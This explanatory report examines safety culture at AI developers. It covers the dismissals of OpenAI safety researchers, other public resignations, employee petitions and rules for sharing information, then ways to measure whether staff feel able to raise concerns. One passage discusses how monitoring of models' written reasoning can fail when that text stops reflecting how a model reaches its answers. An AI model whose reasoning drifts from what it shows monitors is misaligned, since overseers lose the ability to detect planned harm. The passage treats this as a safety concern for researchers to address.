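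Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October with an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the company's oversight bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. The table combines the letter with their separate public statements.

| Researcher | Work | Reason for dismissal, as far as it is known | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR in the investigation of the Hugging Face incident | The way he communicated with METR, which he says OpenAI told him verbally but not in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that the company was still writing |
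| Wang | Co-led the programme on safety cases | Access to an executive's email | The company gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes |
| Balesni | Tested models for misalignment and worked with other companies on keeping models easy to monitor | Not public, but his reply concerns material he shared outside | Board members and senior executives knew about the work. He consulted his managers and removed sensitive details first |

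The three also denied leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, which published an article on 1 September about how hard the model might be to monitor. They said the leak had undermined their efforts to agree limits with other companies. There were also rumours inside OpenAI about a shared board memo, but the three said nobody had raised this with them.

Neither side disputes that OpenAI dismissed all three and gave the handling of information as its reason, that Korbak and Balesni dealt extensively with outsiders, or that Wang opened an email she should not have seen. They disagree about whether any of this broke the rules at the time, and about the company's motive. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as Chan (2026) reports in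 *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

OpenAI later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident, and it does not appear to have since published what the violations were.

Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. Employers often have legal reasons to keep personnel evidence private, and publishing it could reveal the information OpenAI wanted to protect. The researchers were describing their own conduct. They wrote that during the investigation "internal policies were being developed in real time". That could mean OpenAI punished Korbak under a rule that did not exist when he acted, or that he relied too much on his own judgement when he should have asked.

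Even if all three dismissals were justified, the lack of detail creates a problem for the people who remain. An engineer who now deals with METR doesn't know whether Korbak's mistake was to share a document, use the wrong channel or say too much on a call, so her safest course is to tell METR as little as possible.

OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on the safety team. Aschenbrenner later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the alleged leak was a document about safety and security, which he had sent to three outside researchers after removing what he considered sensitive. Balesni's defence is much the same. Such disputes are likely to recur while employees must decide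 for themselves what counts as sensitive.

### What the three researchers asked for

Korbak and colleagues made three recommendations to OpenAI:

- Keep the promise to bring outside evaluators into the company.
- Preserve the ability to monitor the most capable models, and stop developments that would reduce it further.
- Support open discussion between its safety researchers and outsiders, with clear rules on how employees may work with other organisations.

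The first has partly happened. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but METR is part of the limited programme the company announced in November. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under an agreement with the White House and did not mention Altman's broader pledge.

The second recommendation concerns the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Monitors can read this text for signs that a model is planning harm, but the method fails if the text stops reflecting how the model reaches its answer. Korbak had been investigating why this kind of monitoring worked less well on models like Astra. A company that gave up a more efficient design to keep its models' reasoning readable could fall behind a rival that didn't, so Balesni was seeking commitments from several companies at once. The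 letter quotes "Jakub", presumably OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calling this kind of monitoring "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". The concern was therefore acceptable at OpenAI and is a less likely reason for the dismissals, although a company can share a concern and still dislike how an employee pursues it.

OpenAI has done more to set rules for outsiders than for its own staff. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, the company published seven principles for outside assessors about a week before the dismissals became public. They include giving the company time to fix problems before publication. OpenAI's November protocols also cover assessors' conversations with employees. These help an employee who meets Apollo Research's team in the office, but they may not help someone like Balesni, who was negotiating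 with other companies.

### Gebru, Coxon and Robinson

Timnit Gebru left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a research paper. Gebru, who co-led the company's Ethical AI team, had written the paper with colleagues and outside academics on the risks of large language models. Managers asked her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google's employees. She asked who had reviewed the paper and how they had reached their decision, and said that if Google did not tell her, she would arrange a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru said that she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

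Google said the paper ignored relevant research and had arrived too late for a proper review. It also objected to an email in which Gebru had criticised the company to an internal group. Thousands of Google employees and outside academics signed a protest. Two months later, Google dismissed Gebru's co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, for moving confidential files out of the company. Mitchell had reportedly searched her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. The team had lost both its leaders in a dispute about one paper, and Google then promised to change how it handled sensitive departures.

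Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote on X, "Neither company is acting responsibly," and said he was leaving the industry. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. He told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before he would have received any of his shares. That makes it hard to argue that he was exaggerating AI's power to raise Anthropic's value, though it doesn't show that he was right.

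Several people still at Anthropic publicly supported Coxon's concerns. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research, wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* reports that he also said the company did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. In late November The New Voice of Ukraine still described him as Anthropic's head of alignment science, so he apparently kept his post after the remark. After Hubinger's statement, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down.

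David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Robinson's criticism deserves some weight because his job was to explain to the public why OpenAI thought its models were safe.

Public resignations had become fairly common by February 2026. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior people who left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI with public statements in about a week that month, though their reasons varied.

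The four companies' tolerance of public dissent seems to depend partly on what a person needs to reveal. Coxon could say that two companies were racing recklessly without revealing a training method, but his warning gave engineers little they could check or fix. Korbak needed to discuss the details of an incident with METR, and those details were more useful and more sensitive. A company that tolerates dramatic opinions on social media may therefore still make it hard to do technical safety work with outsiders.

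### Petitions and scarce talent

Employees can also pressure a company collectively. More than 1,000 people backed "Pacing the Frontier", a 2026 petition whose signatories included 394 OpenAI employees. The name came from Wang, who had coined "pacing" to mean controlling how quickly developers advance AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* describes what is probably the same petition as a call to control the pace of AI development.

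Top researchers have unusual power because companies struggle to replace them. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that pay packages for the most sought-after researchers had reached hundreds of millions of dollars, and that companies let researchers speak fairly freely on social media. An investor in OpenAI told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep such people. If 20 researchers who could each get another job within a week object to a policy, an executive has to consider how losing them would affect the next model.

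Staff say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers in several states. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California. Its president, Greg Brockman, also dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. It is hard to know how much the staff contributed to these changes. OpenAI attributed its positions to what it saw in its own technology, and Curi's sources noted that executives were also responding to safety incidents and a political backlash.

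Officials in Washington complained that the companies had become inconsistent, opposing some proposals and then supporting them. One person close to the administration said OpenAI's researchers had "neutered" it as a leader on policy, although a White House official called the company an incredible partner. Researchers also complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. The officials complained partly because they had lost, since anyone who wanted less regulation would naturally dislike the change. But a government needs to know whether a company will keep an agreement if its employees object. A company could reduce the problem by consulting staff before it takes a position, then explaining the decision and sticking to it.

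Staff pressure doesn't always favour caution. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board that had dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive reinstated him and resigned. Many of them had a lot of money at stake in a planned share sale. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors left. Whatever the merits of the dismissal, the employees overrode the board that was supposed to oversee him.

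Employees with a higher market value also have more of this kind of influence. A company may change a policy to keep a famous researcher while ignoring a contractor who has found a more serious fault. Petitions are therefore a poor substitute for formal channels, through which companies are supposed to judge a concern by its content.

### Leaving or staying

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who think an organisation is getting worse can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). A credible threat of exit can make voice stronger, because managers listen to people they might lose. But the people who care most about quality, who are also the most likely to complain effectively, often leave first, and the organisation can then get worse with less resistance.

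In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published the essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. In their letter, published the same day, the three researchers instead urged their former colleagues to keep holding OpenAI to its mission.

The case for leaving is strongest for people whose work makes models more capable. When Coxon left, Anthropic lost someone who helped train its models. Safety staff who stay can also make a company look more responsible than it is, and years of small compromises may change what they will accept. Hirschman noticed that an organisation can tame its critics by giving them a recognised role, because everyone then expects their objections and discounts them. People who have left can also speak more freely, which was one of Miles Brundage's reasons for leaving OpenAI in 2024.

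Staying makes more sense for someone who can find faults that nobody else would. If ten of a company's 40 safety researchers leave because they are worried, the company may replace them with ten who aren't, and it will still release its models. Hirschman pointed out that nobody can fully leave an organisation whose harm reaches everyone. A researcher who leaves a frontier developer loses access to its models but would still be exposed to any catastrophe they caused. Outside evaluators also depend on insiders who know which records to ask for.

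Moving to another developer is a common compromise. Jan Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, both left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 (Fortune, 2024). Such moves transfer skill to a competitor that the employee considers more careful, but they also increase competition.

Bengio's advice seems too broad for everyone. Whether a person should stay depends on what they do and whether the company still acts on what they find. An employee can guard against gradual compromise by writing down, in advance, what would make her leave, such as the company releasing a model after it failed a test she considers essential. She can give a copy to a friend outside the company, as long as it contains no confidential information.

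### Rules that reduce guesswork

A company can't remove the conflict between openness and confidentiality, but it can tell employees where the limits are. It could start by sorting information into classes.

| Class | Example | Who may share it outside |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Published test methods, an employee's own opinion about AI risk | Anyone |
| Partner | Results for an unreleased model that METR is examining | Named staff, with that partner only |
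| By permission | A training method that may explain a strange result | Anyone with written approval from the person responsible for the information |
| Closed | Model weights, passwords, private board papers | Nobody, except where the law protects the disclosure |

The usual objection is that managers will classify too much information, because nobody blames them for an unnecessary restriction. Confidentiality labels should therefore expire after six months unless someone gives a reason to renew them. Employees should also be able to challenge a label and get an answer within one working day during an incident.

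For each outside partner, the company should specify which employees may talk to it, whom they may contact there and which channel they should use. Korbak could then have shown which messages were part of his job. Managers might keep critics off the list, which Apollo's list of approved employees at OpenAI might also allow. To reduce this risk, the company could let the evaluator add a few people of its own choice and publish how many requests it refuses. The list should never restrict anyone's legal right to go to a regulator.

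A list of pre-cleared topics would save staff from asking permission for every conversation. A developer might let its safety researchers talk with their counterparts at other companies about how to test for deception, or about general patterns in past incidents. But several harmless facts can together reveal a secret, and a topic that was safe when it was cleared may later expose a new design. Talks between competitors can also raise competition law issues. A security specialist and a lawyer should review the list every quarter, which might take a day.

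Before dismissing someone for a breach, the company should normally give a written warning that names the rule and the conduct. Critics can fairly object that this lets everyone leak once without being dismissed, and that a warned employee might copy files before leaving. The exception for grave breaches addresses most of these concerns, and should cover acts such as selling secrets, deliberately passing on model weights or lying to investigators. While the company investigates, it can suspend the person's access on full pay. It should also make temporary access expire automatically. If Wang's account is correct, a 30-day limit on access to the executive's email could have prevented the episode.

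Someone independent should review any dismissal of safety staff before it becomes final. The reviewer could be a retired judge or an experienced employment lawyer whom the board committee appoints. Within ten working days, the reviewer would read the evidence, hear the employee and the manager, and check whether the company had punished others for the same conduct. The committee would then approve or reject the dismissal. Colleagues would get a short notice saying which rule the person had broken. The notice would leave out confidential details and, if the person prefers, their name.

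Reviewing dismissals of safety staff gives them a privilege that other employees lack and makes poor performers harder to remove. A reviewer paid by the company may also be too deferential. But the burden is small if dismissals are rare, since five cases a year at four days each would take 20 days of a reviewer's time. The privilege is easier to justify for people whose job includes telling executives things they don't want to hear, and heads of internal audit already have similar protection.

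The home insurer needs a much simpler version. It could tell claims handlers, on one page, that they may discuss anything about the AI agent with the testing firm except customers' names and bank details. The same page could include whom to call if they are unsure. For a dismissal, a director who does not manage the claims department could read the file and speak to the handler.

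## How to tell whether the programme and the culture work

Suppose the home insurer's claims handlers report 15 faults in the AI claims agent in June, up from five in May. The agent may have become worse, or the handlers may have decided that reporting faults is safe and worth the trouble. The board can't tell which from the count alone, and if it wrongly blames the agent's performance, it could punish the managers whose staff trust them most.

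### The hospital units that recorded more errors

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) set out to show that hospital units with better leadership and teamwork make fewer medication errors. She studied eight randomly selected units in two city teaching hospitals. For six months, medical investigators looked for errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential written reports. They counted errors that had harmed a patient or could have, and found between 2.3 and 23.7 per 1,000 patient days. Separately, 159 of 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists (55%) answered a questionnaire about their unit.

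Contrary to what Edmondson expected, units whose staff rated the nurse manager's coaching more highly had higher recorded error rates, with a correlation of 0.74 (a perfect match in ranking would be 1). Sicker patients did not explain the difference. She concluded that the recorded rate depended on both how many mistakes people made and how willing they were to report them.

Two further checks supported this explanation. Coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 with errors that investigators also found in charts, and the lower figure could easily be chance. A second researcher, who had not seen the error rates or the survey, then observed each unit and ranked all eight by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, except for one unit. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) quotes a nurse from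 one of the stricter units: "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad."

Eight units is a very small sample, and nearly half the staff did not reply. A direct measure of willingness to report correlated with the error rate at only 0.55, which was not statistically significant. Edmondson also could not separate the errors people made from those that came to light, so the study doesn't show that the open units were safer. But it is a good reason not to treat a low count of reported errors as proof of safety. The units also differed within the same hospital, so a company-wide average could hide a team that is afraid to report errors.

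### Estimating what nobody reported

Hospitals can avoid part of this problem by looking for errors themselves. *Use of Chart and Record Reviews to Detect Medication Errors* cites one study in which independent reviewers found 1,000 errors for each one that staff reported, and another in which computer monitoring found 81 harmful drug events for each one reported. These ratios differ widely, but either would make the official count almost useless as a measure of danger. Some of the underreporting is deliberate. In *Psychological safety and error reporting within Veterans Health Administration hospitals*, Derickson, Fishman and Osatuke (2015) found that a substantial minority of employees said they would not report an error.

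An AI company can do something similar. Suppose the insurer's auditors re-examine the year's AI projects without seeing what staff have reported, then compare the two lists. They can estimate the total number of faults with a formula that biologists use to count fish in a lake:

faults staff reported × faults auditors found ÷ faults on both lists

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Faults staff reported | 20 | 45 |
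| Faults auditors found | 50 | 50 |
| Faults on both lists | 10 | 25 |
| Share of the auditors' faults that staff had already reported | 20% | 50% |
| Estimated total | 100 | 90 |

Reports more than doubled, while the estimated number of faults fell from 100 to 90, a drop that could easily be chance. The share of faults that staff reported rose from 20% to 50%. That is very unlikely to be chance, so the insurer can be fairly confident that its staff now report more of what they see. The formula assumes that staff and auditors find faults independently. If both mostly notice the faults that are easy to spot, the true total is higher than the estimate.

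### Eight measures

A board could follow a programme with eight figures, none of which has a correct level.

| Measure | What it helps to judge | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Median review time, and the time for the slowest tenth | Whether teams can plan around review | Times also fall when reviewers skim |
| Share of projects that review changed | Whether review affects products | Reviewers can demand trivial changes, and the share falls when teams submit better designs |
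| Exceptions granted | Whether the rules are realistic | Zero may mean that teams break the rules without asking |
| Concerns per 100 staff | Whether people speak up | A rise can mean more danger or more trust |
| Time to a written answer | Whether anyone deals with concerns | A quick answer can be empty |
| Share of objections that altered a decision | Whether speaking up has any effect | People who expect to lose stop objecting, which raises the share |
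| Later ratings, promotions and departures of objectors | Whether the company punishes dissent | Cases are few, and some objectors were already doing badly |
| Harms found after release that someone had predicted | Whether warnings reach the people who decide | The figure is zero if nobody writes warnings down |

The board needs both review times because, when the review queue is nearly full, a few projects can wait for months while most pass quickly. The board should not expect people to raise fewer concerns as the company improves, since Stubben and Welch found that companies with heavier hotline use faced fewer lawsuits.

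The last measure is probably the most useful, although it takes the most work. After each harm, an investigator searches the decision file, the record of concerns and any premortem for a warning written before the release. If there was one, the investigator finds out who received it and why it went no further. The company should also count the warnings that did not come true. If staff predicted 200 harms and three occurred, an executive who ignored one of the three was not necessarily careless.

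### Two invented companies

Alder and Birch each have 2,000 employees and review 200 AI projects a year. A director who saw only the first four rows of the table would prefer Alder.

| Over one year | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns raised | 12 (0.6 per 100 staff) | 90 (4.5 per 100 staff) |
| Median review time | 2 days | 5 days |
| Exceptions granted | 2 | 9 |
| Harms found after release | 4 | 11 |
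| Slowest tenth of reviews | Over 45 days | Over 12 days |
| Projects that review changed | 6 (3%) | 50 (25%) |
| Launches with neither a finished review nor an exception | 14 | 0 |
| Median time to a written answer | 38 days | 4 days |
| Objections that altered a decision | 1 of 12 (8%) | 27 of 90 (30%) |
| Objectors who got a lower rating within a year | 5 of 12 (42%) | 8 of 90 (9%) |
| Harms that someone had predicted in writing | 3 of 4 | 1 of 11 |
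| Customers harmed | 9,000 | 400 |

Alder's reviewers approve most projects with little scrutiny and leave the difficult ones waiting. Alder granted few exceptions because 14 teams launched without asking for one. Birch found more harms than Alder, but its staff noticed them while they were still small. Alder's employees had warned of three of its four harms, and the company released the products anyway.

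The figures for objectors need care because there are so few objectors. If one employee in ten gets a lower rating in a normal year, five or more of 12 objectors would get one by chance only about once in 230 times, so Alder's board should ask for an explanation. Three or more would get one about once in nine times, which is not enough to suspect anyone. Birch may still have problems that these figures miss, and it may build simpler products, but the first four rows don't show that Alder is safer.

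### Safety culture in nuclear power and aviation

Counts like these don't explain why people stay silent, so the nuclear and aviation industries also ask their staff. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can call for an independent assessment of safety culture at a plant whose performance has seriously declined. Assessors usually combine an anonymous survey with interviews, document reviews and observation of people at work. A company should analyse separately the answers from people who have used its channels for dissent, because commission employees who had raised objections gave a much worse account than its staff as a whole.

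Boeing is a detailed public example from aviation. After two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, Congress ordered an expert review of how the company managed safety. The panel worked from March 2023 to February 2024 and published its findings in the *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. One team read more than 100 procedures and policies, and another analysed seven surveys by Boeing and two unions. A third interviewed more than 250 people at Boeing and the FAA, from line workers to a Boeing director, for at least an hour each.

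Boeing's safety system followed international standards on paper, but many employees did not know what it was for or how it worked. In 2019 the company had launched Speak Up, a confidential reporting portal, which it described as a preferred channel. Employees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers, who did not consistently enter the reports in the safety system. Directors therefore could not have safely concluded from a low number of portal reports that staff had raised few concerns. People who did file reports did not always learn the outcome, and a manager who set someone's pay might also investigate that person's report.

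Boeing had reorganised its staff to protect the engineers who approve designs on the FAA's behalf, but some of these engineers still reported to their old supervisors. When the panel asked for figures on whether such measures worked, the company supplied none. It measured safety training only by counting the people who had completed it. Product safety accounted for about 4% of the 2022 annual bonus award.

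The panel's evidence was mostly qualitative, so a reader can't tell from "many employees" whether the problem affected 30% or 80% of them. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. Still, it is easy to copy the panel's method of comparing policies with what employees understand of them. An assessor at an AI company could ask 30 engineers, "If you thought tomorrow's release was unsafe, whom would you tell, and what would happen next?", then compare their answers with the written procedure.

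In September 2024, in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations and said it was tracking the completion of each. Completion is the easiest thing to count, but another round of interviews would better test whether employees had come to trust Speak Up.

### Surveys of AI workers

No frontier developer appears to have published a comparable assessment of its own safety culture. Some may survey their staff, as the EU's code of practice encourages, without publishing the results. OpenAI brought in four outside organisations last month to examine its models, safeguards and monitoring, but not whether its employees feel able to object.

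The nearest public equivalent is the Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers admitted keeping quiet about concerns. According to Mousicos, 54% had done so more than once, 42% blamed fear of an industry blacklist and 40% feared losing shares. But the question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so keeping quiet about an exaggerated sales claim counts the same as keeping quiet about a dangerous test result. The survey also covered AI workers in general, so a board can't use its results to judge its own company.

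AIWI has designed a more useful survey with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers what stops them from speaking up and how their companies evaluate concerns. Because the survey is anonymous, it includes questions that only insiders should be able to answer, to filter out impostors. Participation is voluntary, so the survey may attract people with a grievance. AIWI does not plan to compare companies.

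Companies that use AI but don't build it have similar problems. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* reports on a survey by Writer, which sells AI to businesses. In the survey, 28% of employees had seen AI tools produce dangerously wrong, unethical or biased results, and three in ten did not feel safe reporting such behaviour.

Outside ratings mostly assess documents and companies' own answers. The company survey in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) includes 16 questions about whistleblowing, but the institute sends it to companies rather than their staff. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 50% for risk culture partly because its framework mentions employee surveys. Those surveys ask employees to predict AI's capabilities, which has little to do with whether they feel able to criticise a release.

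A company that runs its own survey needs enough replies. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic based a judgement about one model's abilities mainly on a survey of 16 employees. If a company asked 16 randomly chosen employees in a culture survey whether they had hidden a concern, and all of them said no, the true share of employees who had could still plausibly be as high as 17%. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* recommends private interviews that employees can believe are anonymous, and a clear explanation of what their confidentiality agreements allow them to say.

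### When a measure becomes a target

Suppose Alder's chief executive sees the comparison with Birch and ties managers' bonuses to the number of concerns filed. Each manager then asks everyone to file one. Alder soon has more concerns than Birch, but most are trivial, and the serious ones are harder to find. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to push it up or down.

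A target for fewer incidents would be worse. If Edmondson's hospitals had paid managers bonuses for low error rates, the bonuses would have tended to go to managers whom nurses feared. Boeing's 4% was probably too small to change what executives did, but a much larger bonus for a low incident count would have given them a strong reason not to look for incidents.

The safest course is to use the counts only to decide what to investigate, not to set individual pay. If directors want pay to reflect safety, they can judge each executive after an auditor has traced a random sample of concerns from first report to final decision. They can also pair measures so that gaming one worsens the other. For example, the company can track how quickly managers answer concerns and also ask objectors whether the answer dealt with their point. A manager who answers every concern within a day by writing "noted"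 will do badly on the second measure.

### Testing a change in some divisions first

Suppose a developer with 12 teams of 50 people wants to promise a written answer to every concern within five working days. If it introduces the rule everywhere in January, announces layoffs in February and checks in March whether people speak up more, the layoffs may have made staff more frightened, and the rule will look like a failure.

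A staged trial largely avoids this problem. The company draws lots to decide which four teams start in January, which four in April and which four in July. Every team answers the same anonymous survey in December and at the end of each quarter. In March, the company compares the four teams that have the rule with the eight that don't. All twelve have heard about the layoffs. The company uses lots because, if managers could volunteer, the keenest would go first and the trial would partly measure their enthusiasm.

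The trial could detect only a large effect. Suppose 30% of staff normally say they held back a safety concern in the past three months. If all 600 people reply and their answers are unrelated, the March comparison could reliably detect a fall to about 19%. But people with the same manager tend to answer alike, and with a modest allowance for that, the share would have to fall to about 10% for the trial to detect it reliably. Comparing each team with its own earlier answers, and using the results from April and July, would help detect smaller effects.

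Before starting the trial, the company should write down which result would make it drop the rule. It should also compare what staff report with what auditors find, because a rise in reports alone would be hard to interpret. Teams talk to each other, so those still waiting for the rule may change their behaviour early and make its effect look smaller than it is. Protection from retaliation shouldn't be tested this way because everyone needs it from the first day, and no trial of this size could measure the effect on catastrophes. For ordinary changes to deadlines, forms or meetings, though, a staged start takes little more effort than introducing the change everywhere at once. Controlled experiments on responsible AI programmes are rare, so other companies could learn even from a disappointing result.
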